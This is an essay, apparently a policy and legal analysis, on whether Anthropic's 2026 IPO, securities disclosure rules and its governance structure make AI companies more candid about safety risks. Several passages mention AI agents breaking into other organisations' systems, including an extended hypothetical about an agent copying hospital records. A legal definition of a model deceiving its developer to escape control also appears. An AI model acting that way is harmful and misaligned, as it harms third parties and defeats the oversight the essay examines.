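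Fear of AI can also be a direct reason to buy shares. In Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, the investor Paul Kedrosky compared the Anthropic listing to "the last plane out of Saigon", meaning that people see a last chance to make money before AI breaks something or takes their jobs. Shares in an AI company are a kind of insurance for someone who expects to lose a job to AI.

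Warnings may help with recruitment too. Mikhail Samin, who criticises Anthropic on safety grounds, says its public statements attract effective altruists and rationalists, much as OpenAI's nonprofit structure once attracted talent. These two overlapping communities have worried about AI for years.

### Rules that incumbents can bear

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture depends on compliance costs being fixed. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, argues that a large company can easily absorb the cost of an audit but a startup cannot. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, they would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its pace in the first half of 2026, but half the revenue of a startup with $20 million in annual sales. The column adds that Amodei's September essay asked for outside audits but left out product liability, which would cost a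 company more if its products did more harm.

In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, Bolt (2026) reports that Sacks answered the essay by saying that companies that want to slow down don't need anyone's permission. That is a fair point, but Anthropic would lose ground to its rivals if it slowed down alone, so a worried company would also ask for a rule that binds everyone.

The capture argument is weaker against rules that exempt small developers. California's SB 53, for example, requires only large developers to report critical safety incidents. Anthropic's critics on the safety side also accuse it of nearly the opposite. Samin says that it lobbied against regulation. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites critics who say that it opposed independent agencies and whistleblower protections while appearing to support strong oversight. Both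 complaints could be true of a company that wants light rules it helped to write. But such a company would have little need to frighten the public, since a frightened public tends to ask for strict rules.

### Insincere, or sincere and profitable

The strong version of this view is that the companies don't believe their own warnings. Sacks came close to saying this when he told CBS News that it made no sense to run a frontier AI company "if you think Frontier AI is going to end humanity" (Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*). Anthropic gave his argument some support by releasing a new Opus model ten days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

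Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone who believes that may still want to build the technology if they think others will build it regardless. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern neural networks, told Channel 4 News that he isn't convinced by this reasoning as Anthropic applies it to China, but he still thought it good that the company was warning people.

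There is fairly strong evidence that the warnings are sincere. In 2016, years before OpenAI sold a chatbot, Altman said that he and his friends discussed disasters that included an attack by AI, and that he kept guns, gold and gas masks. When the reporter Kevin Roose visited Anthropic in 2023, he found that "dread was a dominant theme" (quoted in Willison 2023). He felt like a food writer at a fashionable restaurant whose hosts would talk only about food poisoning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone.

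All of these people were speaking to the public or the press. Private planning is better evidence of whether companies believe their warnings, because they do not usually rehearse for dangers they have made up. *The Clause That Can’t Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays an October Axios report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately preparing for a public revolt after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI replied that its exercises cover many scenarios and that it treats none of them as inevitable.

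Amodei seems to have held back in the past. He told Big Technology (*The Making Of Dario Amodei*, 2025) that he wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly" as powerful systems came closer. That fits Toner's testimony that people inside the companies talk about AI differently from people outside.

The weak version, which holds only that the warnings are sincere and also profitable, survives all of this. Amodei seems aware of the temptation, since he wrote in 2024 that it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", or promoting what you own. The New Republic's *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?* quotes the line and observes that for years Amodei has instead tended to "drag his book" by warning of catastrophe. On the weak version, those warnings were also good for business. This can distort what the public hears even if nobody lies, because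 a company with ten honest worries can spend most of its time on the three that make its product sound powerful.

### What a reputation for safety is worth

Anthropic has been open about its belief that safety helps it sell its models. Amodei told Fortune that the company found "synergies" between safety research and models that appeal to large businesses, because "businesses value trust and reliability". Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarises his argument that companies want models they can understand and control, and that the world needs the same thing to avoid disaster. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it believed "the market will reward" reliable, trustworthy and secure systems. The Associated Press went further, describing AI's enormous risk and potential together as in some ways Anthropic's "main selling point" (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled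 out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*).

There is some evidence for Anthropic's reputation for safety. The New Republic (2026) reports that in a March 2026 test of ten chatbots by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Claude was one of two that consistently refused to help users plan violent attacks, and the only one that actively tried to dissuade them.

But Anthropic also told investors that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, Wang and Soni of Reuters report. It called safety work "resource-intensive" and said it competes with computing and staff for limited funds. In one sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power the company devoted to AI research. Anthropic also acknowledged that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

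These statements are easier to reconcile if we consider who benefits from each safety measure. A bank that uses Claude will pay for a model that follows instructions and does not leak the bank's data. The bank gains little when Claude refuses to help a stranger make a weapon, and it may lose if Anthropic delays a better model for six months. The market therefore rewards some kinds of safety and penalizes others, and a good reputation may depend mainly on the kinds that customers notice.

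### What the warnings have cost

Anthropic has answered the marketing theory partly by saying that speaking up has hurt it. The company says in its S-1 that its positions and its executives' statements "have attracted" criticism from influential political figures. It lists possible consequences, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. It also says it expects to keep speaking out.

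Some of the costs have already occurred. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two models, and Anthropic disabled them for every customer until the restrictions ended. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that the company told investors it might lose material revenue because of the February events.

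This is decent evidence that a reputation for caution has a downside, but two facts weaken it. The Pentagon dispute began because Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, not because it gave a warning. And government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. The S-1 also raises the larger danger that private customers will delay or avoid buying, but lawyers list such dangers whether or not they expect them.

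### What each view predicts

The two suspicions can be tested against each other, because they predict different patterns of disclosure.

| If this is true | Talk of general or distant danger | News of the company's own failures | What drives the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings sell | Loud | Quiet | Launches and fundraising |
| Money silences | Quiet | Quiet | Bad news waits until the money is in |
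| Neither | Follows the evidence | Prompt, even when it hurts | Events |

Both suspicions imply that a company will stay silent about its own failures, so only the first column can distinguish between them. The second column tests both against the possibility that money makes little difference. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and its public admission of poor test results belong in the bottom row.

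The Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik thinks the top row describes the industry. The newspaper's *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* includes a summary of one of his columns, which says that apocalyptic fears distract people from present harms "just as its promoters hope". Anthropic discusses present harms in its S-1, including risks to children and effects on mental health that "are not yet fully understood". But a prospectus is a poor place to test the idea, because the law pushes companies to disclose such harms there. Essays, advertisements and interviews are better places to test it, because the company chooses what to discuss in them.

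The dangers that help sell a model can be present ones as well as distant ones. Anthropic heavily publicized a specific ability that Mythos already had. A more useful distinction is between danger that comes from a product's power and danger that comes from a defect. A model that can find flaws in major operating systems sounds worth buying, while one that breaks into somebody's website during a routine task sounds faulty. If warnings are marketing, we would expect companies to volunteer news of the first kind of danger and disclose the second only when pressed.

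Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic plays down existential risk in the S-1 fits poorly with the theory that the warnings are marketing, since they are supposedly meant to impress investors. As a possible explanation, The State of AI argues that existential risk was "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss until the company had to put its views in a document that its officers and directors sign. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains instead that the filing contains little about the risks to anyone but investors.

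Timing is harder to use as evidence. Amodei called for a slowdown shortly before the public S-1, which fits the marketing theory, but also just after the public learned of several break-ins by AI agents, which fits the explanation in the table's bottom row. Frontier companies raise money so often that almost any warning comes close to a financing.

### How customers and shareholders responded

The warnings do not seem to have driven customers away. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000, up from about 950 the year before, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then. Growth slowed in the third quarter, when warnings and break-ins filled the news, but revenue still rose 45% in three months.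 Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mostly to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. These figures don't show that the warnings attracted customers, because Claude also became much more useful over the same period, which is enough to explain the growth.

Anthropic's share price doesn't show whether the warnings help to sell the company either. The shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) calls the rise both perverse and sensible, because investors profit if the fears are overblown and their losses won't matter if the fears are right. But buyers had known about the warnings for months, so the rise was not a reaction to them. A real test would track the price in the hours after a company disclosed a specific failure, and by early December Anthropic had been trading for only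 about two weeks.

SpaceX's shares rose 19% on their first day of trading, and its prospectus had 38 pages of risk factors, compared with 93 in Anthropic's. The comparison is rough because SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, but it gives no evidence that investors pay more for a company that warns of catastrophe.

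## The case that disclosure law makes companies more candid

A private company can largely choose what it tells the public. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, counts 999 documents naming Anthropic that other organisations filed with the SEC between 1 January and 17 July 2026. Anthropic had no public filings of its own then. By the end of October, it had published about 240,000 words for which its directors could be sued. The argument that going public makes companies more candid is based on that change.

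Anthropic's S-1 provides some early support for this view. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in an essay that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that five weeks earlier, in the S-1, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. The newsletter is sceptical of Amodei and notes that nobody outside the company can check the dates, but it still believes the delay was real because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

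### What the prospectus has to cover

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the non-financial parts of company filings, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares "speculative or risky" and to explain how each one affects the company or the shares. The company must write in plain English, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk factors* specifies. The rule discourages generic risks that any company could list, and a company that includes them must put them at the end of the risk factor section. If the section runs past 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

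Until 2020, the SEC required companies to disclose their "most significant" risk factors. It then changed the standard to "material" risk factors, hoping for shorter and more specific lists, according to the National Law Review.

Courts decide whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability against its size, as the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion sees a 2% chance of an accident that would cost it $300 billion. The expected loss is $6 billion, or 0.4% of the company's value, and a careful lawyer would probably disclose the risk. Now suppose one of the company's models has actually broken into a stranger's computers, and repairing the damage cost $50 million. That is about 0.003% of the company's value, so the company could argue that the break-in is immaterial.

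In deciding whether an incident is material, a court would consider more than its cost. A small incident can be material if customers learn from it that they cannot trust the product with their own systems. But the company's size also matters, and an incident that would dominate a startup's prospectus might not have to appear in Anthropic's.

### Who can sue

The strongest penalty comes from Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, codified as *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*. It applies if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or left out one that was required or needed to keep the statement from being misleading. Anyone who bought the shares without knowing this can sue the company, everyone who signed the statement, the directors and the underwriters. Buyers do not have to prove intent to deceive, and the company is liable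 even for an honest mistake. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by proving that they investigated with reasonable care. Underwriters therefore have a reason to ask engineers difficult questions before a listing, and no outsider has the same power to question engineers at a company that stays private.

Section 12 (*Civil liabilities arising in connection with prospectuses and communications* in the U.S. Code) covers misleading prospectuses and misleading spoken statements, such as executives' remarks on a roadshow. A buyer can return the shares to the seller and get the money back, unless the seller did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that the statement was false or misleading.

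Rule 10b-5 bans deception in any sale of securities, so it already applied to Anthropic's private funding rounds and staff tender offers. It is harder to use than the law on prospectuses because buyers must prove that the company acted deliberately or recklessly. The Supreme Court also held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that an omission violates the part of the rule on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A private company that says nothing about its incidents is therefore fairly safe, but one that files a prospectus must address them if they are material.

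Damages under Section 11 can be very large. Buyers in Anthropic's public offering bought 1,127 million shares at $83 each, including those the underwriters bought under their option. If news of a concealed incident cut the price to $60, the claims could reach about $25.9 billion, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could prove had another cause.

Even Section 11 liability may not deter a company that cares only about money. The damages roughly repay what buyers overpaid, and Dye showed in a 2015 model that such damages deter too little when some concealments are never discovered. Buyers also have at most three years from the offering to sue. The threat of a lawsuit probably deters directors and executives more, since they can be sued personally, although companies usually insure them.

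Buyers must also prove that their particular shares came from the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). After a typical listing, this is easy until the lock-up ends and insiders' shares mix with the new ones. Because Anthropic let some staff sell on the first day, people who bought its shares on the open market may from the start have trouble proving this.

### Forecasts get less protection in an IPO

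In 1995 Congress created a "safe harbour" that protects companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* protects a company if it identifies the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings, or if the person suing cannot prove that the executive who approved it knew it was false. The protection covers only companies that already report to the SEC, and excludes statements made in connection with an IPO. The usual justification for these limits is that investors have no record by which to judge the forecasts of a company new to the market.

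Anthropic therefore had to write its S-1 without the safe harbour. It could still rely on the older "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which courts hold that a forecast accompanied by enough specific warnings does not mislead. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) describes the doctrine as an important defence where the safe harbour is unavailable.

Amanda Rose, a law professor who wrote to the SEC about the exclusion, argues that it stops management from making nearly all public projections around IPOs, which harms investors. She was writing about business forecasts, but the same pressure applies to forecasts about danger. Much of what people most want to know from a frontier AI company is about the future, such as when its models might build their own successors and how likely it is to lose control of them. A company that gives investors a date or a probability gives them something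 to quote in a lawsuit, and a vague warning protects it about as well as a specific one. Few lawyers would advise a company to print in its prospectus Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong for human civilisation.

### Reports after the listing

Each year, a listed company must file an annual report and three quarterly ones, which its chief executive and chief financial officer certify. It must also update its risk factors when they change materially and report certain events within four business days. Finally, it must maintain procedures that bring important information to the people who decide what to disclose. This duty may matter most for safety, because a chief executive cannot disclose an incident they never hear about.

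None of the events that public companies must report within four business days is a failure of an AI model. The closest is a material cybersecurity incident, which the SEC added in 2023 with attacks on the company's own systems in mind. An AI agent breaking into someone else's systems does not fit that category well, so the company could wait until its next quarterly report to disclose it, and would have to do so then only if it was material.

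The SEC may soon make the reports less frequent. In May 2026 it proposed letting companies replace the three quarterly reports with a single half-yearly one, and it expects to finish several of its reforms in early 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026). It also proposed giving every newly listed company lighter duties for at least five years. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations* reports the SEC's reply that the five-year rule would affect only a small subset of companies. That subset seems to include SpaceX, Anthropic and, once it lists, OpenAI.

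The law firm LKS complains in *The “On-Ramp” Gets Longer* (2026) that new companies would tell the market substantially less. Half-yearly reports would matter more for safety than the five-year rule, because a company could go six months without updating its risk factors. The duties that the five-year rule relaxes mostly concern executive pay and auditors' checks on financial controls.

### When "could" means "already has"

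Suppose that in March an AI company's agent, while doing a routine task, breaks into a hospital's computers and copies patients' records. The safety team tells the chief executive, and the hospital never notices. In October the company files an S-1 warning that its agents "could" gain access to other organisations' systems and that this "could" harm its reputation.

Whether that sentence is misleading depends partly on where buyers sue. Anthropic and OpenAI are in San Francisco, which falls under the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), that court let a shareholders' suit go ahead over Facebook's warning that people might misuse its users' data, when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The court followed its own 2021 ruling against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had found a flaw exposing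 users' private data and then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed.

Other courts are less sympathetic to shareholders. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reasons that a risk factor concerns the future and so would not lead a reasonable investor to infer anything about the present. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which supported Facebook in court, takes the same view. But the US Justice Department argued in the Facebook case that a warning can mislead by hiding earlier instances of the event it warns about, even if harm to the business is not a near certainty. The Supreme Court took up the case but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question.

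The company would next argue that it did not know about the problem. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal of a suit against SunPower, a solar company that had warned in August and November 2021 that its components might fail. Two months after the second warning, it announced it would replace cracking connectors at a cost of about $27 million, and its shares fell nearly 17%. The court held that such a risk has "materialised" only once the company knows about it, and that the shareholders could not plausibly allege that SunPower had known when it gave the warnings. Alston & Bird's *Risk Factors Are Forward-Looking by Design* (2026) welcomes the ruling as a bar to judging companies by hindsight.

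That defence fails in the hospital case because the chief executive had read the report, but it would succeed for a company that never looked. If nobody had searched the agent's records, the word "could" would have been safe under Rule 10b-5, the rule at issue in SunPower. Section 11 does not require buyers to prove that the company knew about the problem, but courts might still read the warning as a statement about what the company knew. The SunPower ruling is fair to a company surprised by a faulty connector, but it gives AI companies a legal reason not to search millions of old transcripts for break-ins.

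After the listing, the company might also invoke the safe harbour for its later reports. The Ninth Circuit made that harder in February 2026, in a case about the toymaker Funko. It held that warning that a problem might happen implies that it has not happened yet, and that the safe harbour does not cover this implied claim because it is about the present. In *Growing Exceptions, Shrinking PSLRA Safe Harbor*, Roberts (2026), a lawyer who defends companies, objects that plaintiffs could frame almost any suit over a forecast this way, which would leave the safe harbour with little to protect.

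The buyers would still have to show that the break-in was material, and the company's best defence may be that it was not. If the hospital never complained and no customer left, the company could argue that nothing important to investors had happened. The buyers would reply that customers stayed only because they did not know about the break-in.

Companies have paid to settle claims over this kind of wording. Facebook paid the SEC $100 million in 2019, and Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay its shareholders $350 million, about 0.02% of its market value at the time. *Forward-Looking Statements* (2026), a post for corporate lawyers, predicts that the SEC will give such claims low priority in the current climate, so private suits are now the main threat.

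The easiest way to avoid the problem is to write "have in the past, and could again". Anthropic used the past tense this way when it told investors that its models "have behaved" in unintended ways. This wording is more candid than "could", and the court rulings are a plausible reason for it. But the law often pushes a company only to admit that something has gone wrong, and the company can do so without saying what happened, when, how often or to whom. Some lawyers also advise opening the section with a disclaimer that any past events are only examples.

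### Harm to everyone else

Securities law protects people who buy shares, so if a company's model helps someone poison a reservoir, the company has to warn investors only insofar as the poisoning might cost them money. That limit explains the gap that Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, criticizes in Anthropic's prospectus. He compares the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam, which tries to identify who was harmed by each. By his reading, the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions "deskilling", the loss of skills among people who let AI do their work.

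He proposes that Anthropic file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", for people who did not choose to invest. In it, Anthropic would explain, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He thinks shareholders would benefit too, since the productivity gains customers pay for look smaller once someone counts the cost of checking. For a legal basis, he points to Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations, which already require Anthropic to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects.

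The proposal addresses a real gap, but some of his examples show how hard such a document would be to write. They include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content for OpenAI. Anthropic could not account for either. A useful statement would have to be limited to harms that the company can trace to its own models, and someone would need to enforce it. A prospectus is enforceable because disappointed buyers can sue. Unless regulators or injured people could take similar action over the second document, it would be another voluntary report like the several Anthropic already publishes.

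### Ninety-three pages

Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, almost five hours of reading for most people. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common in these filings. *The Risk in Disclosing Risk Factors* (Eth and Greer, 2024) explains that companies write them partly because they believe more warnings mean fewer successful lawsuits. Before Anthropic filed, John Coffee, a securities lawyer at Columbia, told the Hindustan Times that the company's disclosures would limit its liability for securities fraud if disaster struck. A company may therefore have more to gain from naming every conceivable danger than from identifying the few that worry it most.

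Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, agrees that the lists have grown too long. He says in Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Offers Details on Planned Disclosure Rule Reforms* that when the SEC extended risk factors to annual reports in 2005, commissioners expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". The 2020 reform was meant to help, but many companies kept their long lists and put a summary in front. Atkins wants to free companies from having to "catalog nearly every conceivable contingency", according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026). With a shorter list, companies might be more honest about their priorities, but they would also have more freedom to leave out an unwelcome incident.

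Studies suggest that the risk factors companies disclose are informative. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, found that riskier companies list more risks and give more space to the kinds they actually face. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, measured the share of the text made up of specifics such as names, places, dates and amounts. Markets reacted more strongly to the more specific reports, and analysts judged those companies' risks better. Risk factor disclosures may be becoming less useful, though. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019), in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, found that markets reacted less strongly to them after the 2008 financial crisis than before it.

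Investors also seem to miss much of what companies disclose. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen compared companies' reports with their earlier ones. Companies that had changed the wording more tended to have worse returns afterwards, and changes to the risk factors predicted returns especially well. Share prices hardly moved when the reports came out, which suggests that few investors had compared them. A first prospectus has no earlier report to compare it with, but once Anthropic has filed a few reports, a changed sentence about model behaviour could be more informative than the original 93 pages.

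*The Information Content of IPO Prospectuses* (Hanley and Hoberg, 2010) provides the best evidence on prospectuses themselves. It separates the text each prospectus shares with other recent ones from the text that is original. Offers with more original text had prices closer to what the market then paid, while standard text had the opposite effect. Anthropic had few examples to copy when it wrote about misaligned AI. OpenAI's lawyers will be able to draw on Anthropic's wording, and the more they reuse, the less investors will learn.

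All these studies measure what investors learned. They leave open whether anyone outside the market became better informed about a danger.

### Silence when interest peaks

The quiet period makes companies cautious about safety disclosure just as reporters and investors start to pay attention. Before a company files publicly, the law bars it from offering its shares, and the SEC interprets "offer" to include publicity that might raise interest in them. One exception allows a bare notice, which is why Anthropic said so little in June. Another protects statements that do not mention the offering and are made more than 30 days before the filing. A third protects factual information of the kind a company regularly gives its customers.

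A company that breaks these rules may have to buy back shares from people who ask within a year. Google's founders gave an interview to Playboy before the company's 2004 listing, and Google dealt with the problem by adding the whole interview to its prospectus.

In October 2026 Anthropic cited these rules when it declined to answer the Los Angeles Times's questions about its filing. But the company still spoke publicly. Amodei's first essay on slowing down appeared 44 days before the public S-1. In October he used X to defend Anthropic's handling of Mythos, and on 9 November the company released two new models. The rules seem to have restricted answers to critics more than the company's own announcements. This is bad for safety because outsiders often learn more from a follow-up question than from a prepared text.

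SEC Chairman Atkins said in May that the gun-jumping rules no longer match how companies communicate, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026). Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposed Reforms to Registered Offerings and Filer Status Framework* (2026) describes an SEC proposal to widen the exceptions for ordinary business communication. The proposal would weaken one excuse for not answering questions, but it would also make promotion easier.

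### Laws that apply without a listing

Several newer rules apply to large AI developers whether or not they sell shares to the public. California's SB 53 came first. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes New York's version, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, the first state law to require outside audits. The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors under a White House accord, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

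| Rule | Start | Main duties, deadlines and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
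| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026; minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027; voluntary |

These state laws fit AI safety better than securities law does. California bans materially false or misleading statements to any audience about catastrophic risk from a developer's models. But the fines are small relative to revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes. A misleading prospectus could cost it thousands of times more than breaking one of these state laws.

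The state laws would also not cover some serious incidents. California counts an incident as critical if it involves death or injury, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The hospital break-in probably meets none of these tests, so the company could keep it from the state, and also from investors if it judged the incident immaterial. California also keeps the reports it receives confidential. The public gets only anonymised summaries, and may wait a year for them even when the regulator learns about an incident quickly.

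Audits could fix the weakness that the SunPower ruling exposed. An auditor with access to a company's records can ask whether anyone has searched them for incidents, which an investor cannot do before buying shares. How much this helps will depend on the standards and the auditors' independence. Under the accord, companies hire their own auditors, as listed companies do for their accounts, and the companies in the 1998 study that inflated their earnings before listing also had auditors.

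## The case that mission-based governance protects safety decisions from investors

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that investors cannot force them to put profit ahead of safety, because outside shareholders do not choose the board. Seven co-founders and the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose Anthropic's board, and a nonprofit foundation chooses OpenAI's. The argument matters for disclosure because leaders have less reason to hide bad news from shareholders who cannot remove them.

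Anthropic makes this argument in its S-1 partly through warnings to share buyers. Its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The co-founders had no extra votes while the company was private. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* said the new votes were meant to insulate them from outside shareholders.

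Without some protection against takeovers, a buyer who thought Anthropic too cautious could acquire most of its votes, replace the board and release models faster. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic says its structure makes an unwanted takeover harder and has no direct precedent among public companies.

### What the directors owe, and to whom

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic lists these three interests on the cover of its S-1.

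Suppose Anthropic's directors are considering whether to hold back a model for six months because of a safety concern, at a cost of $20 billion in profit. They can approve the delay even if shareholders never recover the money. Directors of an ordinary company could probably approve it too, because courts rarely second-guess business decisions, but they would need to explain how the delay eventually serves shareholders. Anthropic's directors can also release the model, reasoning that humanity is better off if a careful company stays ahead of careless ones. Delaware's statute does little to make them put safety first, because it allows either choice if the directors are informed and free of conflicts of interest, and if a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve it.

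Very few people can sue over the balance. In a listed company, Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law requires plaintiffs to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. People harmed by a model cannot use this law unless they own that much stock, and under the statute directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit. This leaves enforcement to investors, who would usually be suing to lower their own profits. A charity that received a large gift of shares and kept them might be more willing to sue.

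A 2020 amendment to the law also made clear that owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing profit against the public benefit, unless it would do so at an ordinary company. Amodei can therefore hold shares worth about $20 billion and still generally count as disinterested when the board votes on a delay.

Courts have rarely tested mission-based governance at a large company. Veeva Systems, the next most valuable public benefit corporation on the US stock market, is worth about $40 billion. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*.

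### Five kinds of share

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Anthropic's five classes of common stock as an "alphabet soup". Only Class A was for sale to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders, staff and other investors | Ordinary matters, with one vote per share and at most 49.9% of the total | Yes |
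| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, plus Anthropic's own charitable fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | Ordinary matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | The election and removal of a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

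Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic tell shareholders about every break-in by its models within 30 days. If the co-founders use the Class F share to vote no, the proposal fails even if every Class A share votes yes. Each of the seven co-founders, including Amodei, has one vote on how to use the Class F share. A majority normally decides, so any four can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

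If the co-founders cannot form a majority, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which draws on the final prospectus. The co-founders also each hold Class A shares that carry another 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express. Together, the seven therefore control about 61% when they all agree.

The Class F share can outlast the departure of several co-founders. If fewer than three eligible co-founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without payment. The two periods total about a year and a half, though the Los Angeles Times, working from the October filing, put the total at about three years. Class A holders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. They still could not replace the board quickly, because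 directors would serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

### Who can overrule the trust

Four of the trust's five trustee seats were filled by late October. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees do not set strategy, and they could remove Amodei only by electing directors willing to dismiss him.

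Anthropic states on the cover of its S-1 that directors elected by the trust will be a majority of the board, but the trust needs the founders' cooperation to fill one of those seats. The trust fills three of the seven seats by itself, and shareholders, which in practice means the co-founders, fill another three. The trust nominates the seventh director, but HeadTopics reports that the board's nominating committee must consent to appointing or removing that director, and that the founders are expected to control the committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on it. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board.

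In early October, Anthropic's board had three directors whom the trust had elected, three whom it had not, and a seat that the trust had left vacant since May. With that seat empty, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive broke ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

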